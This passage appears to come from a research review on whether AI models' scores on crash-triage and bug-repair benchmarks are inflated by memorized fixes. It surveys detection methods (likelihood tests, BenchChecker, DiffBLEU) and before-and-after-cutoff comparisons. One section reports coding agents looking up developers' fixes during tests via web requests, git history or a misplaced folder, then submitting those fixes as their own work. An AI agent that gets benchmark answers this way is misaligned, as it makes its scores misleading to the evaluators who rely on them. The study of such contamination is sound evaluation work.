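Recall can be useful in itself. Many crashes that reach a maintainer come from bugs that someone has already reported or fixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers handle operating system bugs, lists finding an existing fix as a triage task. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) notes that human triagers may also check old issues before marking a crash as a duplicate. A company that runs an old version of a library would benefit from a model that recognises a crash and names the fix.

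People usually read a triage score as a forecast of how a model will do on new crashes, where remembering old fixes does not help. Even for known bugs, searching the tracker has advantages over relying on a model's memory, because it covers fixes made after the training cutoff and leads to a page the maintainer can check.

Recall can also be wrong. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), experts checked models' explanations for 64 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as known CVEs, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. For one Linux function, it cited a CVE number and called both versions vulnerable. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never cited outside knowledge and judged the code about as accurately, so these apparent memories gave Sonnet 5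 no visible advantage.

### Evidence from crash diagnosis itself

No published study seems to have measured how much memorization inflates scores for grouping crashes, judging their severity or explaining them. For finding the root cause, the Linux study by Wang, Wang and colleagues comes closest. They ran their tool on DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. Developers had fixed all 279 of the original crashes by 2023, so the model's training data could have included the fixes. The researchers therefore collected 50 more crashes reported and fixed after March 2025. The tool ranked the right file first for 66% of the old crashes and 70% of the new ones, and the right function first for 33% and 48%.

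The new crashes were easier, because the faulty function's name was missing from the reports and logs for only 24% of them, compared with 41% of the old ones. With the same proportion of crashes without hints, the tool's success rate on the old set would have been about 42%. The tool still did slightly better on the new crashes, so this comparison shows no sign of an inflated score on the old ones. But with only 50 new crashes, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, wide enough to hide a moderate effect.

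Two simpler tools that also ran on DeepSeek-V3 did not rank the right function first for any of the 115 old crashes without hints. If the model had remembered many of those fixes, it should have named at least a few of the functions. Newer models may remember more, since they may have seen the same fixes in more places.

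## How can a tester tell whether a model has seen a bug?

A tester can search a model's training corpus for a bug only if the developer has published the corpus, and the makers of the leading models have not. For those models, the tester has to infer from the output whether the bug was in the training data. Most research on how to do this uses ordinary bugs in Python and Java programs. The methods should also work for crashes in C and C++, but their error rates may differ.

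### Searching an open corpus

The quickest way to search is to look for whole projects. Ramos and colleagues used a public lookup tool to check five sets of bugs against The Stack. In version 2.1 they found 80% of the projects in Defects4J, 65% of those in BugsC++ and 39% of those in GitBug-Java, a 2023 collection designed to avoid leakage. BugsC++ is the closest of these to a crash-triage test because of its programming language.

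A match of this kind doesn't show that the corpus contains the fix, which may be newer than the snapshot. Searching for the repaired code itself, as Lee, Kang and colleagues did for Defects4J, is more direct, but a search under the project's own name can miss copies. Wu and colleagues found that The Stack v2 contains some fixes that are no longer in the project's latest version, which they attribute to old forks and clones. They found this for about 3% of the items in the Python benchmarks they checked and about 10% in the Java ones.

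A model may not be able to recall a fix even if its training data contains it. Wu and colleagues examined 30 problems in SWE-bench Verified that none of the ten best submissions solved, even though the fixes were probably in the models' training data. In 16 of them, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place. For one Django bug, the developers changed a single line in the function `_get_timezone_name`, while an agent rewrote `_prepare_tzname_delta` in a different file. If the model had any memory of the fix, it didn't help the agent find the right function.

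### How probable is the known fix?

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A tester with access to these probabilities can feed in the repaired file and see how well the model predicted each token. The usual summary is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the file, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A file would score 0 if the model were certain of every token, and a file the model saw many times in training should score close to 0.

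Ramos and colleagues applied this test to open models in 2024. The oldest, codegen-multi, scored 0.15 on the repaired files in Defects4J, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 86%. Its score on Java files from new GitHub projects was 5.63 times as high, equivalent to a typical probability of about 43%. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.27 times as high on GitBug-Java as on Defects4J. These ratios are more useful than the raw scores because model families split text into tokens differently.

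The comparison with new code is necessary because a model can easily predict some code it has never seen. New code is an imperfect control because new projects may also differ from older ones in style or subject.

A related test, 5-gram accuracy, gives the model a file up to various points and checks whether its next five tokens match the original exactly. On new projects, models passed nearly half of these checks, probably because much code follows common patterns. On Defects4J, codegen-multi passed 82%. In one case it continued a half-finished Java function for twelve lines without an error, including the programmers' comments. The comments are better evidence of memorization than the code, since a model could work out what the code must do but not how the programmers worded their comments.

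Exact matching can also miss memorized code. Llama 3.1 once added a line break after an opening bracket, so its tokens no longer matched the original's even though the code was the same.

A more serious problem for these tests is that most fixes add only a few lines, which barely affect the average for a file of several hundred. Wu and colleagues measured how well four probability-based methods could pick out contaminated test items. They reported the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random contaminated item above a random clean one. Most of the results were close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

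One of the four methods compares the model's probabilities with those of a second model. For StarCoder2, it scored 0.96 at identifying projects in the training data, but 0.45 at identifying contaminated SWE-bench Verified items. In one of those items, the fix replaced the number 1 with the variable `right`, and the probability-based methods gave the faulty and repaired code almost the same score. The mruby fix, which depends on the difference between 13 and 14, would probably be just as hard for them.

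### Membership inference under harder conditions

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. Experiments often make it easier than it would be in practice. In *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025), the researchers trained each model further on chosen files, with five passes through them, and then tried to tell those files from others. In contrast, a developer's explanation of a typical OSS-Fuzz fix may appear in a corpus only once. One method they compared, PPL-Rank, labels the most predictable half of the files as training data, which makes sense only because the researchers knew that half of them were. It would still flag half the items in a test that contained no training data.

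Poisoned Chalice, a 2026 competition on membership inference for source code, made the task harder by scoring methods, by AUC, on a different model and different files from those supplied for development. One entry, *SERSEM* (Dikici et al., 2026), found that the oddities people leave in code are a much more reliable sign of verbatim memorization than the average probability of a whole file. This is because boilerplate raises the average whether or not the model has seen the file.

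For a crash-triage test, this suggests looking at the unusual names and comments around a fix instead of scoring the whole file. But participants could inspect the models' internals, and all the models had fewer than 7 billion parameters. Testers can't inspect the leading commercial models this way, because those models return only text.

### Asking for an answer without the evidence

Another approach uses only the model's text output, so it works on commercial models too. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of a bug report, and asked which file needed to change. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file the developers had changed.

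OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. About a quarter of the bug reports already contained the path to a correct file, so Liang and colleagues also scored the other problems separately. They repeated the test on three other sets of problems that the models were less likely to have memorized.

| Problems | o3, all problems | o3, no file path in the report |
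|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| 200 other problems from the full SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| 217 newer problems from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| 245 problems from seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

o3 was right more than half the time on newer problems from the same projects, so much of its 76% accuracy seems to come from knowing how these projects organise their files. The other 17 points roughly estimate how much it gained from remembering particular problems. That estimate would be too high if the newer problems are harder, and too low if some of them are older than o3's training cutoff.

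Liang and colleagues also count the models' familiarity with SWE-bench's projects as a kind of memorization. Their evidence is that every model did worse on other well-known projects, such as NumPy and pandas. But this familiarity could also be expertise, so the result is better evidence of whether a score applies to other software than of whether a model remembers the answers.

In a second test, the researchers deleted functions that developers had repaired and asked the models to rewrite them from the bug report and the rest of the file. For Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the repaired code on SWE-bench Verified, against 18.2% on the newer problems. The researchers also compared each answer with both the repaired and the faulty function. The Claude models' answers were closer to the repaired version on SWE-bench Verified, while most models'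 answers were closer to the faulty version on the newer problems. This comparison suits small fixes better than an average over a whole file because it cancels out the code that the two versions share.

A third test gave models only the lines before each repair and asked them to continue. Between 11.7% and 31.6% of the problems had at least one repaired section that a model reproduced exactly. Some of those sections may be only a line long, and a model could get a short line right by chance.

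A tester could adapt the first test to crash triage by giving a model the project's name, the type of error and the crash stack, and asking which function the developers repaired. A right answer would prove little if that function was on the stack, but would be more revealing if it was not. A model that named `gen_assignment` when given the mruby stack would either know mruby very well or remember the fix, and asking it about newer mruby crashes could help show which.

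### BenchChecker, stage one: was the project in the training data?

BenchChecker, by Wu and colleagues, uses the model only to find out whether it was trained on the project. The project's public history then shows whether the fix was in the code at the training cutoff, so there is no need to test whether the model remembers a few changed lines.

In its first stage, BenchChecker looks for snippets that occur several times in the project, such as copied blocks of code, repeated comments or names that keep appearing together, like `enableTypeCheck` and `getOptions`. It cuts each snippet off just before a chosen word and asks the model to continue it many times. If any continuation contains that exact word, the query counts as a hit.

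A model could guess a word that occurs in many other projects from general knowledge, so BenchChecker prefers rare words. It also uses a small language model to estimate how easy each word is to guess from the text before it, and gives more weight to hits on words that are hard to guess. When Wu and colleagues dropped the rule about repeated snippets, the method found only 43% of the projects in StarCoder's training data, instead of all of them. Without the check for guessable words, it wrongly flagged 32% of the projects that were not in it.

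The final step is to decide how many hits are too many for luck. Let P₀ be the chance of a hit for a project that the model has never seen. If BenchChecker makes n queries and gets k hits, the p-value is the probability of getting at least k hits by luck:

p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding up the terms from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n queries are hits. Wu and colleagues found that a P₀ of about 0.08 worked best for Python. Suppose BenchChecker makes 10 queries about a Python project and gets 4 hits. The chance of exactly 4 is 210 × 0.08⁴ × 0.92⁶, or about 0.0052. Adding the much smaller chances of 5 to 10 hits gives p ≈ 0.006. A model that had never seen the project would get at least 4 hits about once in 170 tries, so the project was probably in the training data.

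For Java, the best P₀ was about 0.2, because Java code is more regular and easier to guess. The same 4 hits would then give a p-value of 0.12, which is weak evidence.

| Hits out of 10 | p-value, Python (P₀ = 0.08) | p-value, Java (P₀ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

Anyone applying BenchChecker to OSS-Fuzz projects would first have to estimate P₀ for C and C++. The formula also treats queries as independent, although snippets from one project often resemble each other. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicates to limit this problem.

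Copied code is another source of error. Wu and colleagues ran the first stage on 580 repositories created after the training cutoffs of three models, and it flagged between 68 and 82 of them for each model. Chance should account for about 29 at most. One flagged repository is a collection of Java teaching projects, at least one of which had been on GitHub since 2018. C projects often include copies of other libraries' source code, so a tester could expect the same problem there.

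### BenchChecker, stage two: was the fix still there at the cutoff?

BenchChecker's second stage examines the project's code instead of querying the model. It takes the latest version from before the training cutoff, finds the code that corresponds to the fix, and compares it with the fix using a code-similarity model. If every repaired line has a close match, BenchChecker counts the test item as contaminated. If the comparison is inconclusive, it puts the corresponding code from the later version into the old, faulty version and runs the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the project still had an equivalent repair at the cutoff.

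For the mruby bug, the second stage would compare the corrected condition in `gen_assignment` with the same line at the model's cutoff. A fix this small might cause a false alarm, because the uncorrected line, which compares the count with 14, is almost identical to the corrected one, which uses 13. The tests would not catch the mistake, since BenchChecker runs them only when the similarity score is too low.

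Wu and colleagues tested both stages together on six benchmarks with StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2. They report an AUC of around 0.9, with at most about 10% of clean items wrongly flagged. They treat all three models as trained on The Stack v2, which includes code up to September 2023. But StarCoder and CodeGen2 came out in May 2023, so the labels for what those two models saw in training are doubtful. StarCoder2's results are more reliable, with AUCs of 0.945 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.84 on GrowingBugs, a Java benchmark. The method does worse on Java partly because more of the fixes survive only in old copies.

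### What happens to scores without the contaminated items?

Wu and colleagues then used BenchChecker to filter two public leaderboards, SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. In the first stage, they found the projects of both benchmarks in the training data of every commercial model they analysed, so the filtering depended only on whether each fix was still in the code at the cutoff. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 174 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified remained.

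Success rates dropped most on harder problems. On SWE-bench Verified problems that would take a person one to four hours, the success rates of the ten best submissions fell by over 20% in relative terms. The top submission, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, went from solving 19 of 42 (45%) to 9 of 25 (36%). Solving one more would have cut its relative drop from 20% to about 12%, so the exact figure means little. On problems that would take under an hour, most drops were below 10%. On the medium problems in Multi-SWE-bench, the average drop was about 40%.

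Wu and colleagues also found that the overall drop on SWE-bench Verified shrank from about 40% for 2023 models to 5% in 2025, but the 5% is for Doubao-Seed alone. The other 2025 models lost 8.7% to 14.7%. The trend also looks weaker in percentage points, because losing the same number of points is a smaller percentage drop from a higher score.

| Model, best submission | All 500 problems | After filtering | Points lost | Relative drop |
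|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 29.4% |
| Claude 3.7 (February 2025) | 63.2% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 14.7% |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% |

Memory may not have caused these losses. Most of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified date from before 2023, and nearly all the newer models have training cutoffs in 2024 or later. The problems that remain after filtering are therefore mostly ones whose fix the developers had since removed or rewritten. Code that changes so often may be harder to repair, and sorting the problems by difficulty only partly corrects for this. However, a model may have seen the removed fixes in older copies of the code, in which case the filtered scores are still too high.

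Experiments can show more directly whether overlap raises scores when researchers control the training data. Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues (2026), in *BenchGuard*, ran five such experiments on classifying vulnerabilities from public databases. Scores rose when training and test records overlapped, but the gain disappeared on test records that did not overlap. Their method reduces the influence of near-duplicate and boilerplate records during training, then applies statistical tests to the model's answers to find results that genuine reasoning would be unlikely to produce. Testers can't apply the first part to a commercial model because they don't control its training data.

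BenchChecker also misses much of the contamination that matters for crash triage, because it looks only for code. It would not detect that a model was trained on the commit message that explains the mruby bug, or on an OSS-Fuzz issue with the crash stack. For models trained on whole project histories, Wu and colleagues suggest dropping every test item whose project seems to be in the training data. OSS-Fuzz covers mainly well-known open-source projects, so this rule could leave a crash-triage test with very few items.

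### When the tests find nothing

A model may have memorized a bug even if none of these tests finds a trace of it. A question may lack the detail that would prompt the memory, or the model may give the right cause in different words from the original. Further training can also hide the evidence. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on test questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with worked answers. This raised the average score of one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, from 38.4% to 47.2%, and several detection methods picked up the contamination.

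After training a model on test questions, researchers briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on unrelated questions. All ten detection methods became less accurate, but the model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model given the same training without the test questions. The contaminated model had become about equally confident on questions it had seen and questions it had not, which removed the difference that the detection methods rely on.

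Commercial models go through far more reinforcement learning than this, so a method that worked on StarCoder2 may fail on them. Outsiders can't check by planting a bug in a commercial model's training data and seeing whether the method finds it.

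## Do agents repeat the developers' published fixes from memory?

If a model's repair for a bug is almost the same as the developers' published fix, the model may have remembered that fix from its training data. Shen and colleagues compared AI agents' patches with the published ones for the 300 bugs in SEC-bench and found that, on average, 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers'. The agents had to repair the bugs, whereas in crash triage they would explain them. An agent could also arrive at the developers' patch by working it out or by finding it during the test.

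### How DiffBLEU compares two patches

Ordinary text comparison works badly on patches. Two patches that add the same check can look different because their error messages differ, and a patch that adds a line can look similar to one that deletes it. Shen and colleagues therefore devised a score called DiffBLEU, which adapts an existing measure of code similarity, CodeBLEU, to patches:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × T + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × D

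Each of the four parts runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a full match).

- T is the share of short token sequences in the agent's patch that also occur in the developers' patch.
- K is the same measure with extra weight on the programming language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`.
- C compares the structure of the code around the change, such as its conditions and loops.
- D compares the data flow, meaning which statements supply the values that other statements use.

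T and K cover only the changed lines. Before calculating them, the software drops comments, replaces literal values, such as numbers and error messages, with placeholders, and marks each token as added or deleted. C and D also cover the nearby code that the changed lines depend on.

Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorized if it scores above 0.75. Matching only the developers' wording or only the surrounding code is not enough, because T and K together contribute at most 0.6 to the score, and C and D at most 0.4. A patch with 0.9 for both T and K, 0.6 for C and 0.5 for D would barely count as memorized, with a score of 0.76.

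Because of the placeholders, two patches that differ only in a number get the same T and K. For the mruby bug, where the developers changed a 14 to a 13, a patch with the wrong number could score as high as the right one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not mean a patch is correct.

To set the threshold, they picked 100 random bugs from ARVO and had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write a patch for each. Three security researchers independently judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' fix, and the majority decided. The team then tried the threshold on another 100 bugs. The researchers judged every patch above it to be similar to the developers' fix, along with 1.1% of the patches below it.

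With 100 patches, 1.1% can only mean one missed patch among the roughly 90 that DiffBLEU didn't flag, so it flagged 13 at most. Even if it was right about all 13, its true rate of false alarms among flagged patches could still be as high as 20%. A more basic limit is that the researchers judged only whether two patches looked alike, so the check shows that DiffBLEU is good at finding similar patches, but not that the model wrote those patches from memory.

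### What happened on SEC-bench

Shen and colleagues tested three models in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the function or other piece of code that the developers had repaired, along with some definitions from header files, and asked for a patch. The model could not see the rest of the project or run anything. In the second, they ran the model as an agent with the whole repository, the sanitizer report, the PoC and the commands to build and test the program. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands, each with a budget of $5 per bug.

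The table gives the share of patches that scored above 0.75, with the corresponding number out of 300.

| Model and agent | Model alone | Agent with the repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% (25) | 22.0% (66) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% (32) | 27.7% (83) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% (39) | 24.3% (73) |

The agents wrote patches similar to the developers' fixes about twice as often as the models alone, even though the models alone were told which code to repair and the agents had to find it. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent sees more of the project, and that this helps the model recall the fix. This is plausible, since names specific to a project seem to be a strong cue for memory.

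Their example is a bug in OpenEXR, a library for high-dynamic-range images (OSS-Fuzz issue 42517450). The developers added a boundary check that prints an error message. Codex added the same check in the same place, with the same return value. It worded the error message slightly differently, added a comment, and changed a loop limit that the developers had left unchanged.

Shen and colleagues present this as a possible sign of contamination, but it is weak evidence. The obvious repair for a missing boundary check is to add one just before the program uses the value. If other checks in the same function already print an error and return the same value, a careful programmer would write the new check the same way. The change to the loop suggests that Codex did at least some work of its own, because it could not have copied that change from the published fix.

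### Does a similar patch mean a remembered one?

Many of the fixes are so small that two programmers could independently write the same one. According to Lee and colleagues, the reference patches in their original 200 SEC-bench tasks edit 17.3 lines on average, and a few very long patches raise that average (the longest edits 650 lines). When a fix consists of one condition and an early return, there are few sensible ways to write it. DiffBLEU also ignores comments and the wording of messages, so it counts even fewer differences between such patches.

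Analysis without recall could also explain why the agents did better than the models alone. An agent can compile its patch, rerun the PoC and try again if the program still crashes. It can also read the functions that call the faulty one and see how the project usually handles errors. Both should bring its patch closer to a good repair, and the developers' fix usually is one. Shen and colleagues report that Codex stopped the crash in 97.3% of the tasks but give no such figure for the models alone, so it is unclear how much of the difference arose because more of the agents' patches worked.

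A smaller problem is that some of SEC-bench's reference patches may not be the developers' own. Its software takes patches from the developers' commits where it can, but an AI agent writes the patch if no suitable commit exists or the existing fix fails. Lee and colleagues had people check these patches against the official ones, but a model cannot have memorized a patch that another model wrote for the benchmark unless the benchmark itself was in its training data. It is unclear how many of the 300 tasks have such a patch.

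The best control would be to run the same agents on bugs whose fixes became public after the models' training cutoffs. If 20% of those patches also scored above 0.75, most of the similarity in SEC-bench would come from bugs having natural repairs. If almost none did, memory would be the better explanation. Shen and colleagues did not run this control. They did test the same three agents on their own benchmark, where at most 1.4% of patches scored above the threshold. But they had moved and rewritten those bugs and chosen only ones with fixes off the crash stack, so differences other than memory could also explain the lower rate.

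When Liang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on Python functions, Claude 4 Opus's overlap with the real fixes was about half as large on the newer problems. Their measure of overlap differs from DiffBLEU, so the proportion does not carry over. But the result suggests that a good part of the resemblance to developers' fixes in SEC-bench would remain on bugs that no model had seen.

Shen and colleagues write in their discussion that their study does not aim to identify the exact training data that a model memorized. But elsewhere they call every patch above the threshold memorized, and a reader who sees only the 25% figure could easily take it as a measurement of memory.

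The figure is best read as a rough upper limit on how often the agents repeated a whole fix. It gives little evidence of how often they remembered part of one, such as which file the developers changed, because a patch based on a partial memory could still score well below 0.75.

Even if every similar patch came from memory, the effect on SEC-bench's score might be small. Codex passed 292 of the 300 tasks. If its 66 similar patches all passed, it also passed 226 of the other 234 tasks, or 96.6%. If it had solved the remembered bugs at that rate, its score would have been less than one percentage point lower. The loss would be larger if the remembered bugs were unusually hard. SEC-bench accepts any patch that stops the crash, so remembering a fix can do little to raise the score, and many of the other 226 patches may not be real repairs.

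### Patches that follow the crash stack

Codex's patches matched the crash report more often than they matched the published fix. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex changed a function on the crash stack in 81% of its patches. For the 92 bugs whose published fix was outside the crash stack, it did so in 64%, or about 59 patches, and all of these stopped the crash. These two percentages imply a share of about 88% for the other 208 bugs.

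An agent that remembered the developers' fix for one of those 92 bugs should have edited a function that the stack does not list. A patch can change functions both on and off the stack, so some of the 59 may also include the right repair. Most are probably more like the type check in mruby.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Lee and colleagues ask agents to make minimal changes so that the crash points in the report no longer trigger, and Shen and colleagues followed that setup in their SEC-bench study. The instructions also mention analysing the root cause, but adding a check at the crash site meets their main requirement. They are probably not the whole explanation, because incomplete checks near the reported crash were still the most common mistake when Shen and colleagues explicitly told agents to repair the root cause in their own benchmark. Such checks accounted for 41 of the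 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed stricter tests.

The 81% and 64% figures do not rule out memory in the remaining patches, since a model can remember some fixes and guess at others. Dividing Codex's 66 similar patches between the 208 bugs with a fix on the stack and the 92 with a fix elsewhere would help show whether they come from memory. If they are similar because the repair is obvious, nearly all of them should be among the 208, where the crash report already points to the right function. If they come from memory, they should be fairly common among the 92 as well. Shen and colleagues had the patches for this comparison but did not report it.

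In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) offer another reason to doubt that agents mostly repeat fixes. They collected 112 old bugs from projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, each with tests that the developers added with their fix. A faithful copy of the fix would pass those tests. In their main experiments, the agent had no access to the project's later history or the internet.

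With Claude Opus 4.7, the agent stopped the crash for 90.2% of the bugs but passed the developers' tests for only 60.7%. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, it stopped 92% of the crashes on the 25 C and C++ bugs but passed the developers' tests for only 36%. In one PHP bug, a function that builds a list of numbers crashed on certain mixtures of types. Rejecting all such mixtures stops the crash, but it also rejects a number combined with a numeric string, which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' test includes that case.

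Le and colleagues argue that if agents mostly succeeded by recalling the exact fixes, their patches would pass these tests far more often. This is a good argument about the patches that failed, but it doesn't show how the agents produced the ones that passed. The share of bugs with patches that passed the developers' tests rose from 43.8% with Sonnet 4.0 to 60.7% with Opus 4.7. The later model could have analyzed the bugs better, but it could also have seen more of the fixes in training.

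### Finding the fix during the test

An agent with a command line and a copy of the project may be able to look up the fix instead of remembering it. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination. It would produce the pattern Shen and colleagues found, with more similar patches from agents than from models alone, because a model without the repository cannot look up the fix.

Le and colleagues describe three cases in which Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the answer this way. They deliberately left out the usual precautions to see what would happen.

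The first bug was in a Go package for the xz compression format, where a function that reads numbers could consume unlimited input. Le and colleagues left Claude Code's web search and page-fetching tools on, which is the default setting. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests, and the last one retrieved the developers' fix. Eleven turns later, it submitted a patch and cited the web address it had taken the approach from. The patch passed both the PoC and the developers' test.

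In the second case, the agent didn't need the web. The bug was in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous content from HTML, and the description said it repeated an earlier issue. Le and colleagues had left the project's full version history in place, and the agent searched it for the earlier issue's number, found a commit with the same kind of change, and followed it almost line by line.

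Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would have done the same. The commit appears to have been part of the earlier repair, and if so, a maintainer could also have used it when the new bug came in. This case differs from the xz one because people diagnosing a new crash ordinarily read the project's history, but they could not use a fix that the developers had not yet written.

The third case came from how Le and colleagues had arranged the files in an earlier version of their test. They told the agent to consult a folder for instructions on building and testing the program, but the folder also contained the developers' fix. For a bug in PHP's debugger, the agent read the folder's configuration file, which gave the location of the fix, and then made the same edits as the fix. When Le and colleagues checked a full run, a mistake of this kind affected about 5% of the bugs.

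In all three cases, the agent would have passed a test that counted only successful patches. Evaluators using a similarity score would have flagged the patches but attributed them to memory. Only the agent's log shows whether it looked up the fix, because a lookup leaves a web request, a search of the history or an opened file.

### Could this have happened on SEC-bench?

SEC-bench has the weaknesses that made the first two cases possible. In a survey of 13 benchmarks and datasets, Le and colleagues found that SEC-bench leaves the full version history in the agent's copy of the project and allows outgoing network connections by default. Lee and colleagues used that history to build the benchmark, instructing an AI agent to inspect candidate fixes with the `git show` command. An agent taking the test could run the same command if it knew or could find the right commit's identifier.

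Lee and colleagues deleted patches from the bug reports and, in their own experiments, turned off browsing for the agents that had it. But deleting a patch from the report helps little if the repository contains the same patch a few commits later, and an agent without a browser can still download a page through the command line.

Shen and colleagues report disabling web search and browsing when they tested agents on their own benchmark. They do not report doing this for the SEC-bench study, or removing the version history there. They also do not report searching the agents' logs for lookups. Some of the patches they call memorized may therefore have been copied from fixes that the agents found during the test.

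However, the agents probably did not routinely search the history for fixes. If they had, they would not have put so many patches at the crash site when the developers' repair was elsewhere. On the mruby bug, an agent that had read the commit message would hardly have settled for a type check. About three quarters of the agents' patches were also below the similarity threshold. Lookups could still account for part of the increase from 11% to 25%, because that increase is only about 42 bugs per agent.

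Checking this would take little new work. The researchers could search the existing logs for commands that read later commits or contact outside sites. They could also repeat the test with the history removed and the network off. Any patches that still scored above 0.75 for similarity would have to come from memory or analysis.

### Removing the answers from the test

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, which takes such precautions, has 77 challenges from 43 projects, each based on a published bug report. The agent gets the faulty version of the source code and a test program that feeds inputs to it, and must produce as many different crashes as it can.

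The researchers remove the original PoC, the version history and the bug report from each challenge and keep them private. They give the challenges neutral names, such as "avro-03", that do not reveal the faulty function. Shell commands have no network access, so the agent cannot download the original issue or fix. The researchers accept any crash that occurs the same way three times, provided it is not in the test program itself. They therefore do not need to compare the program before and after the fix, and they leave out the repaired version.

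These measures block lookups but don't erase what a model remembers. The model still learns the project's name and can read its source code, and the bug report may have been in its training data. It has fewer cues than in SEC-bench because it receives neither a bug description nor a crash stack. Remembering one published bug also helps less when other crashes count too.

Claude Opus 4.8 produced at least one crash in 60 of the 77 challenges, and none of the three models tested produced a crash in 13 of them. Published reports existed for all 13, although some may be too recent to be in the models' training data. The result is not direct evidence about whether agents repeat published fixes, because the agents were looking for crashes and wrote no patches.

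The same precautions would work for patching and for questions about root cause, but deleting the whole history would remove useful information. People investigating a real crash often want to know when and why a line changed, which they can learn from the developers' earlier commits. A triage test could instead keep the commits up to the faulty version and delete everything after it. An agent could then use the history as a maintainer would, though for a repeated bug like the one in bluemonday, the earlier repair might still reveal most of the answer.

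## Are bugs disclosed after the training cutoff a clean test?

An agent that cannot look up a bug's fix may still reproduce it from its training data. Testing a model on bugs disclosed after its training cutoff should prevent this, and the gap between its scores on those bugs and on older ones should show how much memorization helped. This works only if the newer bugs are absent from the training data, about as hard as the older ones, and numerous enough for a gap to show.

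### CyberGym's before-and-after comparison

Wang and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, dividing CyberGym's 1,507 bugs into those disclosed before and after each model's cutoff. They used results from the standard task, in which the model ran in the OpenHands agent with a limit of 100 steps per bug. Only four of their eleven models had more than 50 bugs after the cutoff, the minimum they set for the statistics.

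They applied two standard tests to each pair of success rates, Fisher's exact test and a z-test. Each gives a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large. The table adds a 95% confidence interval for each gap, calculated from the published counts with Newcombe's method, which suits small percentages. A positive gap means the model did better on older bugs.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Gap in points | 95% interval | p-values (Fisher, z) |
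|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.6 | −9 to +5 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | +4.1 | −1 to +7 | 0.13, 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −0.2 | −7 to +4 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.4 | −5 to +2 | 0.77, 0.77 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had a limited effect, because every p-value was above 0.1. Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer bugs, which is some evidence against a large effect. But GPT-4.1's success rate on newer bugs was little more than half its rate on older ones.

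When the GPT-4.1 agent received only the code, without a description of the bug, it reproduced 5 of the 142 newer bugs (3.5%), the same rate as on the whole benchmark. Adding the description raised its success rate to 9.7% on older bugs but only to 5.6% on newer ones. CyberGym's descriptions are reworded commit messages, so we would expect this pattern if a description helps the model remember a bug it has seen. But the description added only three successes on the newer bugs, so chance could easily explain the difference.

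Wang and colleagues also checked whether the newer bugs were harder. They compared the lengths of the original PoCs, because agents find long inputs harder to build than short ones. The lengths were very similar before and after the cutoffs. This rules out a difference in difficulty due to PoC length, but a bug can be hard for other reasons, such as a vague description.

### What could the comparison have detected?

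A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that there is no effect. GPT-4.1's interval runs from about −1 to +7 points, and at the top of it, memory would account for three quarters of the model's successes on older bugs. At the top of the other models' intervals, the share would be between about two fifths and two thirds.

The intervals are wide because the newer groups are small. The usual formula for the standard error of a gap between two success rates shows this for GPT-4.1:

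SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[0.0974 × 0.9026/1,365 + 0.0563 × 0.9437/142] ≈ 0.021

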